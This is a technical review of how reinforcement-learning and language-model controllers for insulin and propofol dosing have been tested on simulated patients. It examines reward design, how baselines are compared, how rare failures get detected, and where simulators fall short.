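Fox and colleagues used the soft actor-critic algorithm, which trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates how much total reward will follow a given dose in a given situation. The actor is the policy, and training shifts its doses towards those with high estimates. "Soft" refers to a bonus for varying the doses, which keeps the policy trying alternatives during training. They switched this randomness off for testing. The networks process the four hours of readings and doses in order, carrying a summary forward from step to step. Their input does not include the time of day.

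The virtual patients need between 16 and 68 units of insulin a day, so a single dose scale would suit few of them. Fox and colleagues multiplied the policy network's output, which lies between −1 and 1, by a ceiling based on each patient's basal rate. They treated negative outputs as no insulin. When they removed the negative half of the range for one child, the share of test runs that ended in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) rose from zero to 6.6 per cent. Removing the patient-specific ceiling for four difficult patients raised their median Magni risk from 9.92 to 11.23.

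Each of the 30 simglucose patients had a separate policy, trained on about 16.5 simulated years. The training was done three times, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs of ten days, for a total of 90,000 test days per method. Each main meal had a 95 per cent chance of happening and each snack a 30 per cent chance. Meal sizes and times were also random.

The simplest baseline, basal-bolus, imitates a careful wearer by giving a fixed basal rate and a bolus computed from the exact carbohydrate content of each meal. It adds a correction for high glucose unless there was another meal in the previous three hours. The PID controller receives no meal information, and Fox and colleagues tuned it for each patient to minimise the same Magni risk. They also combined the two, with calculated boluses at meals and PID control in between, and gave the learned policy the same mealtime boluses.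 An "oracle" policy received the simulator's 13 state variables directly, which no real device could do. Its score is a rough upper limit on what better sensing could achieve.

| Controller | Meals announced | Magni risk | In range (%) | Below 70 (%) | Above 180 (%) | Failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 0.12 |
| Learned policy | No | 6.50 | 72.7 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 0.07 |
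| Learned policy, adapted from another patient's | No | 6.83 | 71.9 | 1.0 | 26.6 | 0.22 |
| Basal-bolus | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1 | 2.6 | 23.9 | 0.26 |
| PID with meal boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 18.7 | 0.00 |
| Learned policy with meal boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 0.00 |
| Oracle | Full state | 3.58 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.01 |

Apart from the failure rates, these are medians over the test runs, so the time columns do not add up to exactly 100.

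Without announced meals, the learned policy's Magni risk was 27 per cent lower than PID's, but its time in range was only one percentage point higher, or about 14 minutes a day, and it spent slightly more time above range. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer lows, which Magni risk weights most heavily. About 11 of 9,000 runs failed under PID and about 6 of 9,000 under the policy, too few to show a difference in failure rate.

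The abstract gives a stronger impression, reporting that median risk fell by nearly half, from 8.34 to 4.24, and that total time in hypoglycaemia fell from 4,610 days to 6. The risk figures compare basal-bolus with the learned policy that has meal boluses, which still relies on the wearer to count carbohydrates. The six days are also hard to reconcile with the detailed results, in which a quarter of that policy's runs spent at least about 0.9 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL. Those runs alone would add up to some 200 days.

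Fox and colleagues also compared their policies' 60 to 80 per cent time in range with the 52 per cent that another group measured in people managing their own insulin. But their simulated patient reached 71 per cent with ordinary basal-bolus dosing, so most of the gap between the learned policies and real people comes from the simulated setting, where carbohydrate counts are perfect and nobody exercises or falls ill.

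The results are better evidence that the policy mainly lacked meal information. Adding it took the policy from 6.50 to 4.24, about three-quarters of the way to the oracle's 3.58. Most of the remaining difficulty in the simulated task is therefore detecting when the patient has eaten. The learned policy does this faster than PID, with insulin delivery peaking about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with 60 for PID.

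### Failures that testing can miss

Fox and colleagues trained their policies for 300 rounds, called epochs, during which a safe policy could become dangerous and then recover. They therefore tried each epoch's policy on ten days of separate validation data and compared three ways of choosing one for the final test. Almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure when they used the policy from the last epoch, and nearly a fifth did when they used the one with the lowest validation risk. The failure rate dropped to 0.07 per cent when they first discarded every epoch in which validation glucose had fallen below 30 mg/dL and then chose the lowest-risk policy from the rest.

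Screening hundreds of candidate policies takes only computing time in a simulator, but with a real patient it would mean trying them all on that person, including many that are dangerous. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, therefore tested a close copy of Fox and colleagues' policy using its final weights. They argue that this is closer to how a continually adapting device would behave. Time in range was 34.9 per cent, and 13.3 per cent of runs ended with glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

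Emerson and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the missing selection step, but shorter training may also have contributed. They describe a training set of 208 days per patient for each algorithm. Fox and colleagues' own policies failed in more than 17 per cent of runs at every stage before the fiftieth epoch, which is equivalent to 1,000 days of training.

A long test can also miss rare failures. To save data, Fox and colleagues took a policy trained on one patient and adapted it to others in the same age group. The adapted policies failed in 20 of 9,000 runs, but in none of the first 450, which cover more than 12 simulated years. At the overall rate, 450 runs would produce one failure on average, so the chance of seeing none was about 37 per cent. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For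 450 runs that is 0.7 per cent, three times the rate in the full test.

Fox and colleagues also cut the runs from ten days to three, saw five failures instead of 20, and concluded that longer runs fail more often. Five is close to the six expected from three-tenths of the simulated time, so there is no sign that failures become more frequent as a run goes on. More worryingly, adaptation introduced failures. The borrowed policies never failed before training on the new patient, but they failed in 0.5 per cent of runs after five epochs and in 0.22 per cent at the end, even though their median risk had fallen from 10.31 to 6.83.

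None of these virtual patients eats to correct low blood glucose. A real person who felt shaky would drink some juice, which is why Fox and colleagues call the catastrophic failures "manageable". The simulated death rate is therefore probably too high. But the omission also leaves the policies untested on a common event. They respond to any sharp rise in glucose as a likely unannounced meal, and a rescue snack causes such a rise in someone who was recently dangerously low.

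The policies for one virtual patient, adolescent#002, failed in a different way. They never gave any insulin, and the patient's glucose was above range 97 per cent of the time. The termination penalty applied only when glucose left the survivable range, and adolescent#002 is the only one of the 30 virtual patients who stays under the upper limit of 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin. Giving none therefore avoided the penalty. The ordinary rewards were so small compared with the penalty that they had little effect on training, and the policy stopped exploring before it could learn that moderate doses are better. This was a failure of training rather than reward hacking, because the policy also scored badly on the proxy. Starting from another patient's policy cut the time above range to 39 per cent. The failure also depended on the simulator, which does not model ketones. A real person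 with type 1 diabetes who went without insulin for ten days would be at risk of fatal ketoacidosis.

### Policies that learn the timetable

Fox and colleagues expected a learned policy to benefit more than PID from regular habits. They tested this on one virtual adult who ate the same three meals every day, with no snacks. Only the meal times varied, with a standard deviation of 10 hours, 1 hour or 6 minutes. From the least regular schedule to the most regular, median risk fell by 12 per cent under PID, from 9.66 to 8.53, and by 24 per cent under the learned policy, from 8.33 to 6.36.

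Regular meals seldom come close together, which helps any controller, so some of the gain does not depend on prediction. The rest of the gain suggests that the policy had learned something about the meal schedule. Without a clock, it would have to infer the schedule from the traces of earlier meals and doses.

A controller that learns when meals usually come can help a person who eats on schedule, but it is hazardous if that schedule exists only in the simulator. The virtual patients in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) never skipped a meal and always ate within 30 minutes of the set time. In the one day of treatment that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast and before the morning snack, although nobody had announced either. They think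 the controller had probably learned the fixed times.

Dosing ahead of a meal is good practice when the meal is certain, because insulin acts slowly. If a real patient slept through breakfast, the same dose would lower glucose with no food to balance it. Tests in which every virtual patient always eats breakfast can't reveal that risk. Fox and colleagues found that more varied training reduced failures. On seven difficult patients, policies trained on the same random meals and sensor noise after every restart failed in 2.05 per cent of test runs, compared with 0.15 per cent when the meals and noise changed each time.

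### Learning from recorded doses

Emerson and colleagues mainly aimed to avoid any trial and error on the patient. They recorded 208 days of simulated treatment for each of the 30 virtual patients, with a PID controller setting the basal rate and some random variation added to its doses. Offline algorithms then learned from the recordings. The best overall, TD3-BC, trains a policy to raise its estimated future reward while penalising it for straying from the recorded doses. The penalty is needed because the recordings contain no evidence about doses that were never given, and an algorithm can easily overestimate how well such doses would work.

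TD3-BC kept glucose in range 65.3 per cent of the time, against 61.6 per cent for PID, a gain of almost an hour a day. It also cut time below range from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. BCQ reached 65.8 per cent in range but raised time below range to 1.0 per cent. No offline policy failed in 270 ten-day runs, though by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

The comparison with PID is slightly uneven. A standard calculator gave the meal boluses in both cases, but only the offline policies received an estimate of the carbohydrates still being absorbed, which Emerson and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain. The quality of the recordings mattered more than the algorithm. When TD3-BC learned from recordings of the 20th-best PID tuning instead of the best, it improved on that tuning by 3.9 percentage points but was 13.2 points below the policy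 that had learned from the best one.

One of their robustness tests shows the weakness of time in range as a score. They overstated the carbohydrates in every meal by up to 40 per cent, so the calculator gave too much insulin. Time in range rose for both controllers because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after meals, but the patients became more prone to low blood glucose.

### Why scores from different studies do not line up

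Zhao and colleagues report a median time in range of 87.45 per cent with no meal announcements, about 15 percentage points above Fox and colleagues' policy. Across 30 virtual patients there were no failures, and glucose never fell below 50 mg/dL. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, and added two layers of protection.

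The first is the reward, which is based on a glucose risk index with its lowest point at 112.5 mg/dL. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a policy never gains by ending an episode. The reward is halved outside the target range and is zero below 50 mg/dL. The second is a module that multiplies the policy's dose by

(glucose / 112.517) × (glucose / previous reading)²

The "safety module" used by Zhao and colleagues stops insulin completely below 80 mg/dL and reduces it at night, but above 112.5 mg/dL it often increases the dose. When glucose rises from 170 to 180 mg/dL between readings, for example, it multiplies the dose by 1.8. The module is in effect a small hand-written controller that responds to the level and direction of glucose, much as PID does. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of their ten changes to the training algorithm but report no trial without the module, so it is unclear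 how much of the 87 per cent is due to learning.

Zhao and colleagues did not rerun Fox and colleagues' policy but copied its published scores, which came from different meals. Zhao and colleagues' simulated adults ate 290 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day, whereas Fox and colleagues' formula gives roughly 180 grams for a 50-year-old of 70 kilograms and 170 centimetres. These larger meals make the task harder, but their punctuality makes it easier. The two effects may roughly cancel, since PID with announced meals scored 76.5 per cent in both studies. That makes Zhao and colleagues' 15-point lead more credible than the mismatch in meals alone would suggest. The matching PID scores do not support their comparison of risk scores, 5.77 against Fox and colleagues' 6.50, because they used a formula with a different zero point from the Magni risk that Fox and colleagues reported.

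| Study | Meal information for the learned policy | Test days per patient | Time in range, learned (%) | Time in range, PID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | None | 3,000 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Fox and colleagues | Meal boluses | 3,000 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| Emerson and colleagues | Meal boluses and carbohydrate estimate | 90 | 65.3 | 61.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | 10 | 87.5 | 76.5 (with meals announced) |

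All three studies used the same 30 virtual patients, but PID with meal boluses scored 76.5 per cent in two studies and 61.6 per cent in the third. That 15-point difference has nothing to do with learning, yet it is as large as the biggest improvement any of the groups attributes to learning. Zhao and colleagues saw no failures in 30 ten-day runs, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent per run. Their best result, 99.1 per cent, came from adolescent#001, the patient they had used for all their exploratory experiments. This patient may be easy to treat, but design choices tuned on one patient also tend to suit that patient best.

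Basu and colleagues altered the simulator itself, so their results can't be compared directly with those of other studies. They made the sensor perfect, ended episodes at 200 mg/dL instead of simglucose's usual 350, and started each one between 150 and 195. Fox and colleagues' policies spent about a quarter of their time above 180, so many of their routine highs would count as deaths under this rule. Basu and colleagues also allowed only whole-unit doses, whereas simglucose accepts any dose up to 30 units. Their best policy never gave more than one unit at a time, and they suggest that two might have been enough to cause a fatal low. The largest dose that Zhao and colleagues' policy chose in testing was 0.52 units, which Basu and colleagues' policies could not give. The changes suit a narrow test of whether a policy needs to know about earlier insulin, but they make the scores useless for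 judging how well it would control glucose.

If two controllers face the same virtual patients, meals and sensor errors, with equal information and equal tuning, a better score shows only that one handles the simulator's equations better by that measure. This can justify further testing, and researchers can drop a controller that fails in simulation before trying it on people. But the result is not evidence about conditions the simulator leaves out. For example, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the 2008 and 2013 versions lack the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose. A score on simglucose therefore can't show how a controller would handle that rise.

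### Controllers from 2026

Much of the recent work combines the learned component with other control methods and safety limits. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with model-predictive control. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) go further in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* and make reinforcement learning optional. Their predictive controller learns its own model of the patient, plans under simulated disturbances, and keeps the chosen dose within fixed limits. They warn that group averages can hide low blood glucose in vulnerable virtual patients. Frost and colleagues address another weakness of the 2020 design by training on 18 of the 30 patients and reserving 12 for validation and testing.

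Some similar-looking scores from 2026 do not come from simulated trials. Taku, Gupta and Singhal, in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a policy on the recorded data of 12 people and report 64.06 per cent time in range, with a mean glucose of 80.06 mg/dL. These two figures are hard to reconcile. If they describe the same values, and none is below 40 mg/dL, glucose must have been under 70 mg/dL for at least a fifth of the time to give a mean this low, which is five times the consensus limit.

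Two groups have used language models to choose insulin doses. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy and converted its readings and doses into text. Two open 8-billion-parameter language models then learned to imitate the doses and add an explanation for the patient. Fixed rules check every dose before the pump delivers it. They cap the insulin on board and block boluses when glucose is near the low range and falling fast.

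| Controller | Adults: in range (%) | Adults: failed (%) | Adolescents: in range (%) | Adolescents: failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus with carbohydrate-counting errors | 69.8 | 0.35 | 70.2 | 0.00 |
| Original learned policy | 69.1 | 2.79 | 63.7 | 4.93 |
| Language model (LLaMA 3.1) | 73.5 | 1.60 | 64.3 | 1.48 |

Failure means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, a much broader definition than Fox and colleagues'. The language model did better than the policy it had learned to imitate. Sarkar argues that this is because turning doses into words smooths out extreme ones. The rule-based check could have the same effect, and Sarkar reports no test that separates the two explanations. In adults, the language model failed more than four times as often as basal-bolus, and in adolescents basal-bolus was better on both measures, though it had the advantage of announced meals. A note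 to the results describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper on the original policy's algorithm, so it is unclear which numbers come from new simulations. The results are weak evidence until someone repeats the trial.

In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models, with no further training, to a simulated pump and monitor, and let each model decide once an hour what to do. A model could also order finger-prick tests, give fast-acting carbohydrate, replace the infusion set and keep notes on the patient from day to day. Li and colleagues built their own simulator and 212 three-day tasks that include exercise, illness, faulty sensors and leaking pumps, most of which simglucose lacks. They compared the models with OpenAPS, an open-source controller that people with diabetes developed for their own use.

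The score runs from 0 to 100. Half of it is time in a narrow range of 72 to 144 mg/dL, and the rest reflects steadiness and the avoidance of lows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and OpenAPS 71.2. The other four language models scored between 66.3 and 70.6. About two-thirds of Claude's lead over OpenAPS came from more time in the narrow range (54.6 per cent against 51.6). These percentages are lower than the 70s and 80s of the simglucose studies only because the range is much narrower.

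Claude and OpenAPS did not have the same tools. As Li and colleagues describe it, OpenAPS adjusts the basal rate and gives small boluses, so it can't give carbohydrate to a patient whose glucose is falling. In two of the three cases they examine closely, Claude did better mostly by avoiding low glucose, with the help of finger-prick tests and carbohydrate. A fairer test would pair OpenAPS with a simulated wearer who eats when a low-glucose alarm sounds.

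In the third case, an adolescent's infusion set leaked repeatedly, so most of the insulin never reached her body. Claude replaced the set about 13 hours after the first leak began, and delivery recovered. When the leak returned on the second and third days, Claude attributed the high glucose to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept ordering more insulin. It requested 60 boluses in three days and never changed the set again. Her glucose was in the narrow range 11 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent under OpenAPS.

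## Trials of learned propofol controllers on simulated patients

Two patients of the same age, weight, height and sex can need very different amounts of propofol. Nobody can measure this difference before the operation, so a controller has to infer it from the patient's response. Groups that have trained propofol policies built their own virtual patients, largely to reproduce this variation. They have no shared set comparable to the 30 virtual patients in simglucose.

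### Two patients at the same concentration

Suppose two patients have the same propofol concentration in the brain but different half-effect concentrations, 3 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL, the same as milligrams per litre) in one and 5 in the other. Both have a score of 95 when awake and a curve with a slope of 2:

BIS = 95 / (1 + (c / half-effect concentration)²)

At a concentration of 2.85 µg/mL, the sensitive patient has a BIS of 50, in the middle of the target band, while the resistant patient has a BIS of about 72 and may be conscious. The resistant patient needs 4.74 µg/mL, two-thirds more, to reach 50, but that concentration would lower the sensitive patient's BIS to 27.

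Such a pair is unusual but not extremely rare. In *Automated Multi-Drugs Administration During Total Intravenous Anesthesia Using Multi-Model Predictive Control*, Aubouin-Pairault, Fiacchini and Dang (2023) drew their virtual patients from a distribution in which about one random pair in 22 differs by at least this ratio.

A feedback controller doesn't need either half-effect concentration as an input. The resistant patient's reading of 72 is above the target, so the controller raises the infusion until the reading falls. The delay between blood and brain limits how fast this works. If the controller could raise the blood concentration to 4.74 at once and hold it there, the score would drop below 60 after about 1.6 minutes at Zaitri and colleagues' transfer rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) uses a slower rate that includes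 the monitor's delay, which lengthens the wait to 4.2 minutes.

A delay in deepening anaesthesia matters because the patient may be awake and unable to move. A controller can shorten the delay by raising the blood concentration of propofol above its target, but the pump can't remove the excess, so a sensitive patient may stay too deep until the body clears it. Aubouin-Pairault's group measured this trade-off in 500 simulated patients during induction. A PID controller reached a BIS between 45 and 55 in 1.2 minutes on average, but one patient's BIS fell to 24. Their predictive controller ran 45 patient models in parallel and chose doses using the one that best matched the readings. It took 2.2 minutes on average and never let BIS fall below 38, though one patient took 9.7 minutes to reach the target range. A controller therefore has to respond within a minute or so when a reading shows that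 anaesthesia is too light, then allow a few minutes for the drug to act before adding much more.

### Moore's simulated surgical patients

Moore's group developed the earliest of these policies. One version could choose only 0, 20 or 40 milligrams of propofol, according to *Reinforcement learning-based control of drug dosing* (Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad, 2020). The 2014 version chose one of 15 infusion rates, from 0 to 60 milligrams a minute, every five seconds. Its simulator combined Schnider's three-compartment model, an effect site and a BIS curve fitted to 18 healthy volunteers.

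The policy was a large table whose inputs came from only two numbers, the gap between the smoothed BIS reading and the target, and the change in that gap over 15 seconds. Like Basu and colleagues' basic insulin policy, it had no record of earlier doses. The reward was minus the size of the gap. Moore and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.69 per five-second step, so a reward one minute ahead counted for about 1 per cent of its full value. A dose has its peak effect on BIS after 2.7 minutes on average, when the reward counted for less than one part in 100,000. Training could therefore reward a dose only for the beginning of its effect. The second input probably made up for some of this, since a policy can learn to cut the infusion while BIS is above target but already falling fast.

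Moore and colleagues trained their controller on one simulated patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kilograms. They varied only the speed at which propofol transferred to his brain, by up to 25 per cent. Training took a week of computing and covered 50 million episodes, or nearly 8,000 simulated years. They then tested the controller on 1,000 simulated patients with different bodies and transfer speeds, adding random noise to the readings and imitating surgery with sudden shifts in BIS, four-fifths of them upwards. Each patient spent 80 minutes at each of three BIS targets (40, 50 and 60). In the typical patient, BIS stayed within 5 points of the target for 82.4 per cent of the time once it had settled.

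An earlier trial by the same group, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient* (Moore, Quasny and Doufas, 2011), compared a learned policy with a PID controller, also on 1,000 virtual patients. The policy kept BIS within 5 points of target for 80 per cent of the maintenance period, while PID did so for 57 per cent. The policy took longer than PID to put patients to sleep, but it overshot less and settled sooner.

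Under PID control, BIS was typically 8.5 per cent below target, which is about 4 points too deep at a target of 50. PID's accumulated-error term is meant to remove lasting offsets like this, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Moore's group argues that tuning has limits, because fixed settings that suit one patient at one depth work poorly for other patients and depths.

The way the virtual patients varied may also have made them too easy to control. Moore and colleagues made a patient resistant to propofol by adding a constant to the BIS score, which does not change how much each extra dose lowers the score. In the two-patient example, resistance changes that response as well. At a BIS of 50, the score falls by about 17 points per µg/mL in the sensitive patient and 10 in the resistant one. The virtual patients' different transfer speeds did vary their response to a dose. Moore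 and colleagues concluded only that the policy was suitable for their study in volunteers, since they had not verified the model of patient variation.

### Neural networks and a badly placed rival

In *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown replaced the table with a small neural network and trained it on varied patients from the start. The simulator again used Schnider's compartments, but its output was a general index of unconsciousness from 0 (awake) to 1. Unlike BIS, this index rises as unconsciousness deepens.

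The network received four inputs: the distance from the target, the change in the reading over 30 seconds, the target itself, and a forecast of how the propofol concentration in the brain would change over the next 30 seconds with the pump off. The forecast came from a generic patient model given the actual dose history, so this policy had the information that Moore's lacked.

For each round of training, Schamberg and colleagues simulated 16 operations on one virtual patient, kept the best 30 per cent and adjusted the network to make the choices in those operations more likely. They then drew a new patient. Using one patient per round prevented the selection from favouring patients who are easy to treat. The reward was minus the total distance between the target and the true level of unconsciousness, and the true level is available only in a simulator.

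The simulated patients were 18 to 90 years old and weighed 50 to 100 kilograms, with half-effect concentrations of 2 to 6 µg/mL and slopes of 5 to 9. Each patient's values stayed fixed throughout the operation, although *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* notes that a real patient's handling of the drug can change within a short time. The simulator did not include surgical stimulation.

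Across 1,000 test patients, the policy's typical error was 1.7 per cent of the target, compared with 3.4 per cent for PID. The policy was at least 5 per cent off target for 6.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.4 per cent for PID. Total propofol use was almost the same, at 2,430 milligrams for the policy and 2,457 for PID.

Schamberg and colleagues tuned the PID controller on a single generic patient, with a half-effect concentration of 2.5 and a slope of 5. Those values lie near the bottom of one test range and at the bottom of the other, whereas the policy was trained on the whole range of test patients. The researchers accept that other tuning methods might improve PID, and they attribute the policy's advantage mainly to its richer inputs. A conventional controller could also use the dose forecast, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from learning.

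In a later version, the policy could choose any infusion rate. Schamberg, Badgeley and colleagues (2022) report in *Continuous action deep reinforcement learning for propofol dosing during general anesthesia* that this policy had an error of 1.9 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for a PID controller. The policy's errors varied more between simulated operations, with a spread of 1.8 percentage points compared with 1.1 for PID.

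| Trial | Surgical stimulation | Typical error, learned policy (%) | Typical error, PID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, 2011 | Yes | 3.75 | 8.6 |
| Moore and colleagues, 2014 | Yes | 3.33 | Not compared |
| Schamberg and colleagues, 2020 | No | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The 2014 and 2020 trials differed in more than their controllers, so the lower errors in 2020 don't mean that neural networks control anaesthesia twice as well as tables. Moore and colleagues calculated their 2014 errors from smoothed but still noisy readings, so even perfect control would have scored above zero. Schamberg and colleagues calculated their 2020 errors from the true simulated level, and they didn't simulate disturbances from surgery.

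The simulated patients also differ in their sensitivity to propofol. At the half-effect concentration, BIS falls at a rate of about 8 points per µg/mL in the typical patient of Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues, 22 in that of Zaitri and colleagues, and 50 in the generic patient of the 2020 trial. The same dose adjustment therefore has a much larger effect in some simulators than in others.

Learned policies also lack the formal stability analysis that engineers expect. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown's 2020 lecture *Automating Anaesthetic Delivery with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares them with PID and similar controllers, which engineers have established methods of testing for stability, and lists "No formal analysis" for deep reinforcement learning. Researchers are also still developing conventional controllers. *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics* (2025) and *Incremental Model Predictive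 Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (2026) are both about predictive control, which is a more demanding comparison for learned policies than a PID controller tuned on one patient.

### What a BIS reward leaves out

Moore's reward and Schamberg's 2020 reward both depend only on distance from the target. With a target of 50, a controller therefore earns the same reward at a BIS of 5, when the brain is nearly silent, as at 95, when the patient is wide awake. Training episodes had a fixed length, so a policy could not avoid further penalties by killing the patient, as it could under Magni risk, but it also incurred no extra penalty for an extreme overdose.

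Rewarding closeness to the target can also give the worse of two operations the higher score. Suppose policy C holds BIS at 60, the lightest level the guidelines recommend, throughout a three-hour operation. Policy D holds it at 50 for 90 per cent of the time but lets it rise to 80 for the other 18 minutes. Most anaesthetists would choose C. The bell-shaped reward in the table, from a 2025 study described below, equals 1 at a BIS of 50 and 0.61 at 30 or 70.

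| Formula | Policy C | Policy D | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus distance from 50 | −10 | −3 | D |
| Minus squared distance | −100 | −90 | D |
| Bell-shaped reward | 0.88 | 0.93 | D |
| Time between 40 and 60 | 100% | 90% | C |

All three smooth formulas penalise C for a harmless offset that lasts the whole operation. Time in the band ranks these two correctly, but it is constant outside the band, so, like the binary glucose reward, it would give a policy no guidance on the way down from 95.

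None of them includes blood pressure, so a policy can hold BIS at exactly 50 while the patient's circulation fails. Padmanabhan and colleagues included both BIS and mean arterial pressure in their policy's goal and trained it on a simulator that models both. They had already combined the two in *Closed-loop control of anesthesia and mean arterial pressure using reinforcement learning* (2015).

Pain is harder to include because none of these models measures it directly. In Moore's simulator, an incision raises BIS, and the controller is rewarded for giving more propofol. Propofol is not a painkiller, so the controller can restore BIS without treating the pain, for which an anaesthetist might give an opioid instead.

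Rewards based on distance also leave out how long the patient needs to wake up. Two infusions can produce the same BIS during surgery, and so earn the same reward, yet leave different amounts of propofol in muscle and fat. A penalty on total drug use is a rough substitute for a proper recovery term, which would need the expected end time of the operation. The 2022 policy does not receive that time, according to MIT News' *Research advances technology of AI assistance for anesthesiologists*.

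A reward can also penalise abrupt changes, for example by deducting points in proportion to the difference between consecutive infusion rates. Neither Moore's reward nor Schamberg's 2020 reward does this. The 2022 policy adjusted the dose as often as every five seconds, whereas anaesthetists adjusted it every 20 to 30 minutes. This switching is harmless in a simulator because the compartments smooth it out. A steadier infusion would be easier for a clinician to check, but a heavy penalty on changes would also delay the response to an incision. Some designers instead limit the size of each change, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (Zarei and Torgerson, 2025).

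### How the weights make patients light or deep

A designer who fears awareness might penalise each point above the BIS target of 50 three times as heavily as each point below it. Because BIS fluctuates, the total penalty is smallest when the controller aims low enough that BIS is above 50 only a quarter of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the average BIS is then about 46.6. With a ratio of nine to one, the average is 43.6, and many readings fall below 40. Penalising low readings more heavily has the opposite effect and leads to lighter anaesthesia.

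A penalty on the drug can have a more sudden effect. If the two patients from the earlier example have the same body as Zaitri and colleagues' 53-year-old man, holding a BIS of 50 requires a steady infusion of about 5.1 milligrams a minute in the sensitive patient and 8.5 in the resistant one. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each BIS point away from 50 and 4 points for each milligram per minute. Holding the target then incurs a penalty of 20 points in the sensitive patient and 34 in the resistant one. Giving no propofol incurs a penalty of 45 points in each, because both have a BIS of 95 when awake, so the best policy anaesthetises both.

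If the weight rises from 4 to 7, the penalties for holding the target become 36 for the sensitive patient and 59 for the resistant one. The best policy still keeps the sensitive patient at exactly 50, but it gives the resistant patient no propofol at all. The designer sees no gradual lightening of anaesthesia beforehand, because below a critical weight the gain from each extra point of depth outweighs the penalty for the drug it requires. With squared distance, anaesthesia does lighten gradually, and even a small drug penalty leaves every patient slightly light. In both cases the drug penalty most affects the patients who need the most propofol, who are already at the greatest risk of waking.

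A modest dose penalty seems to help in practice. Schamberg and colleagues' 2022 study compared three rewards. According to MIT News, the policy sometimes gave too much propofol when there was no dosing penalty, and sometimes too little when only overdosing was penalised. The version that penalised every dose learned fastest and had the smallest error, with a typical offset of 1.1 per cent. The penalty probably helps by discouraging the controller from adding more propofol before earlier doses have reached the brain. Its weight must have been well below the level at which leaving a patient awake scores better than anaesthetising them, at least for the patients in the test.

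### Two drugs and a simulator learned from surgical records

Anaesthetists usually combine propofol with a painkiller such as remifentanil, a short-acting opioid that also strengthens propofol's effect on BIS. In the model that Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues use, BIS depends on the sum of two fractions, each drug's concentration divided by its half-effect concentration. Propofol alone at 4.47 µg/mL gives a BIS of about 49, and so does propofol at 3.35 µg/mL with remifentanil at 4.8 ng/mL, although only the combination provides pain relief. A reward based on BIS is the same in both cases, so the designer has to set the balance between the drugs separately. Aubouin-Pairault and colleagues did this by weighting each drug's infusion rate.

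*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Personalized Automated Anesthesia Control*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, used a broader reward that covered anaesthetic depth, circulatory stability and drug use. One policy set both infusion rates in AReS, an existing patient simulator. It performed about as well as a PID controller optimised for a narrower task, a more modest result than those of the BIS-only trials.

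Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from DiabAgent's, gave each drug its own policy in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control*. The two policies share a single reward, so the training algorithm must estimate how much each drug contributed to it. The simplest of the seven methods they tried estimates a value for each policy's dose and adds the two. Others combine the estimates with another network, which can represent drugs that reinforce each other.

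Li and colleagues built their simulator from recordings of 550 general and 459 thoracic operations in VitalDB, a public database. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on four-fifths of the recordings. It takes 15 values, including BIS, blood pressure, heart rate, drug concentrations and the volumes infused, and predicts nine of them 30 seconds later. Repeating the prediction simulates a whole operation without compartment equations in the simulator itself.

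The recordings include real incisions, bleeding and changes in blood pressure, which the basic propofol model lacks. However, the reward is the bell-shaped formula above, applied to BIS alone. Li and colleagues chose BIS because it had the greatest influence on their models' predictions, but the best predictor is not necessarily the outcome that matters most to the patient. Here, the policy that controls the painkiller gets no direct reward for relieving pain. Zarei and Torgerson describe cooperating policies in general as sharing a reward for BIS, stable blood pressure and the avoidance of unsafe states, but Li and colleagues' formula includes only BIS.

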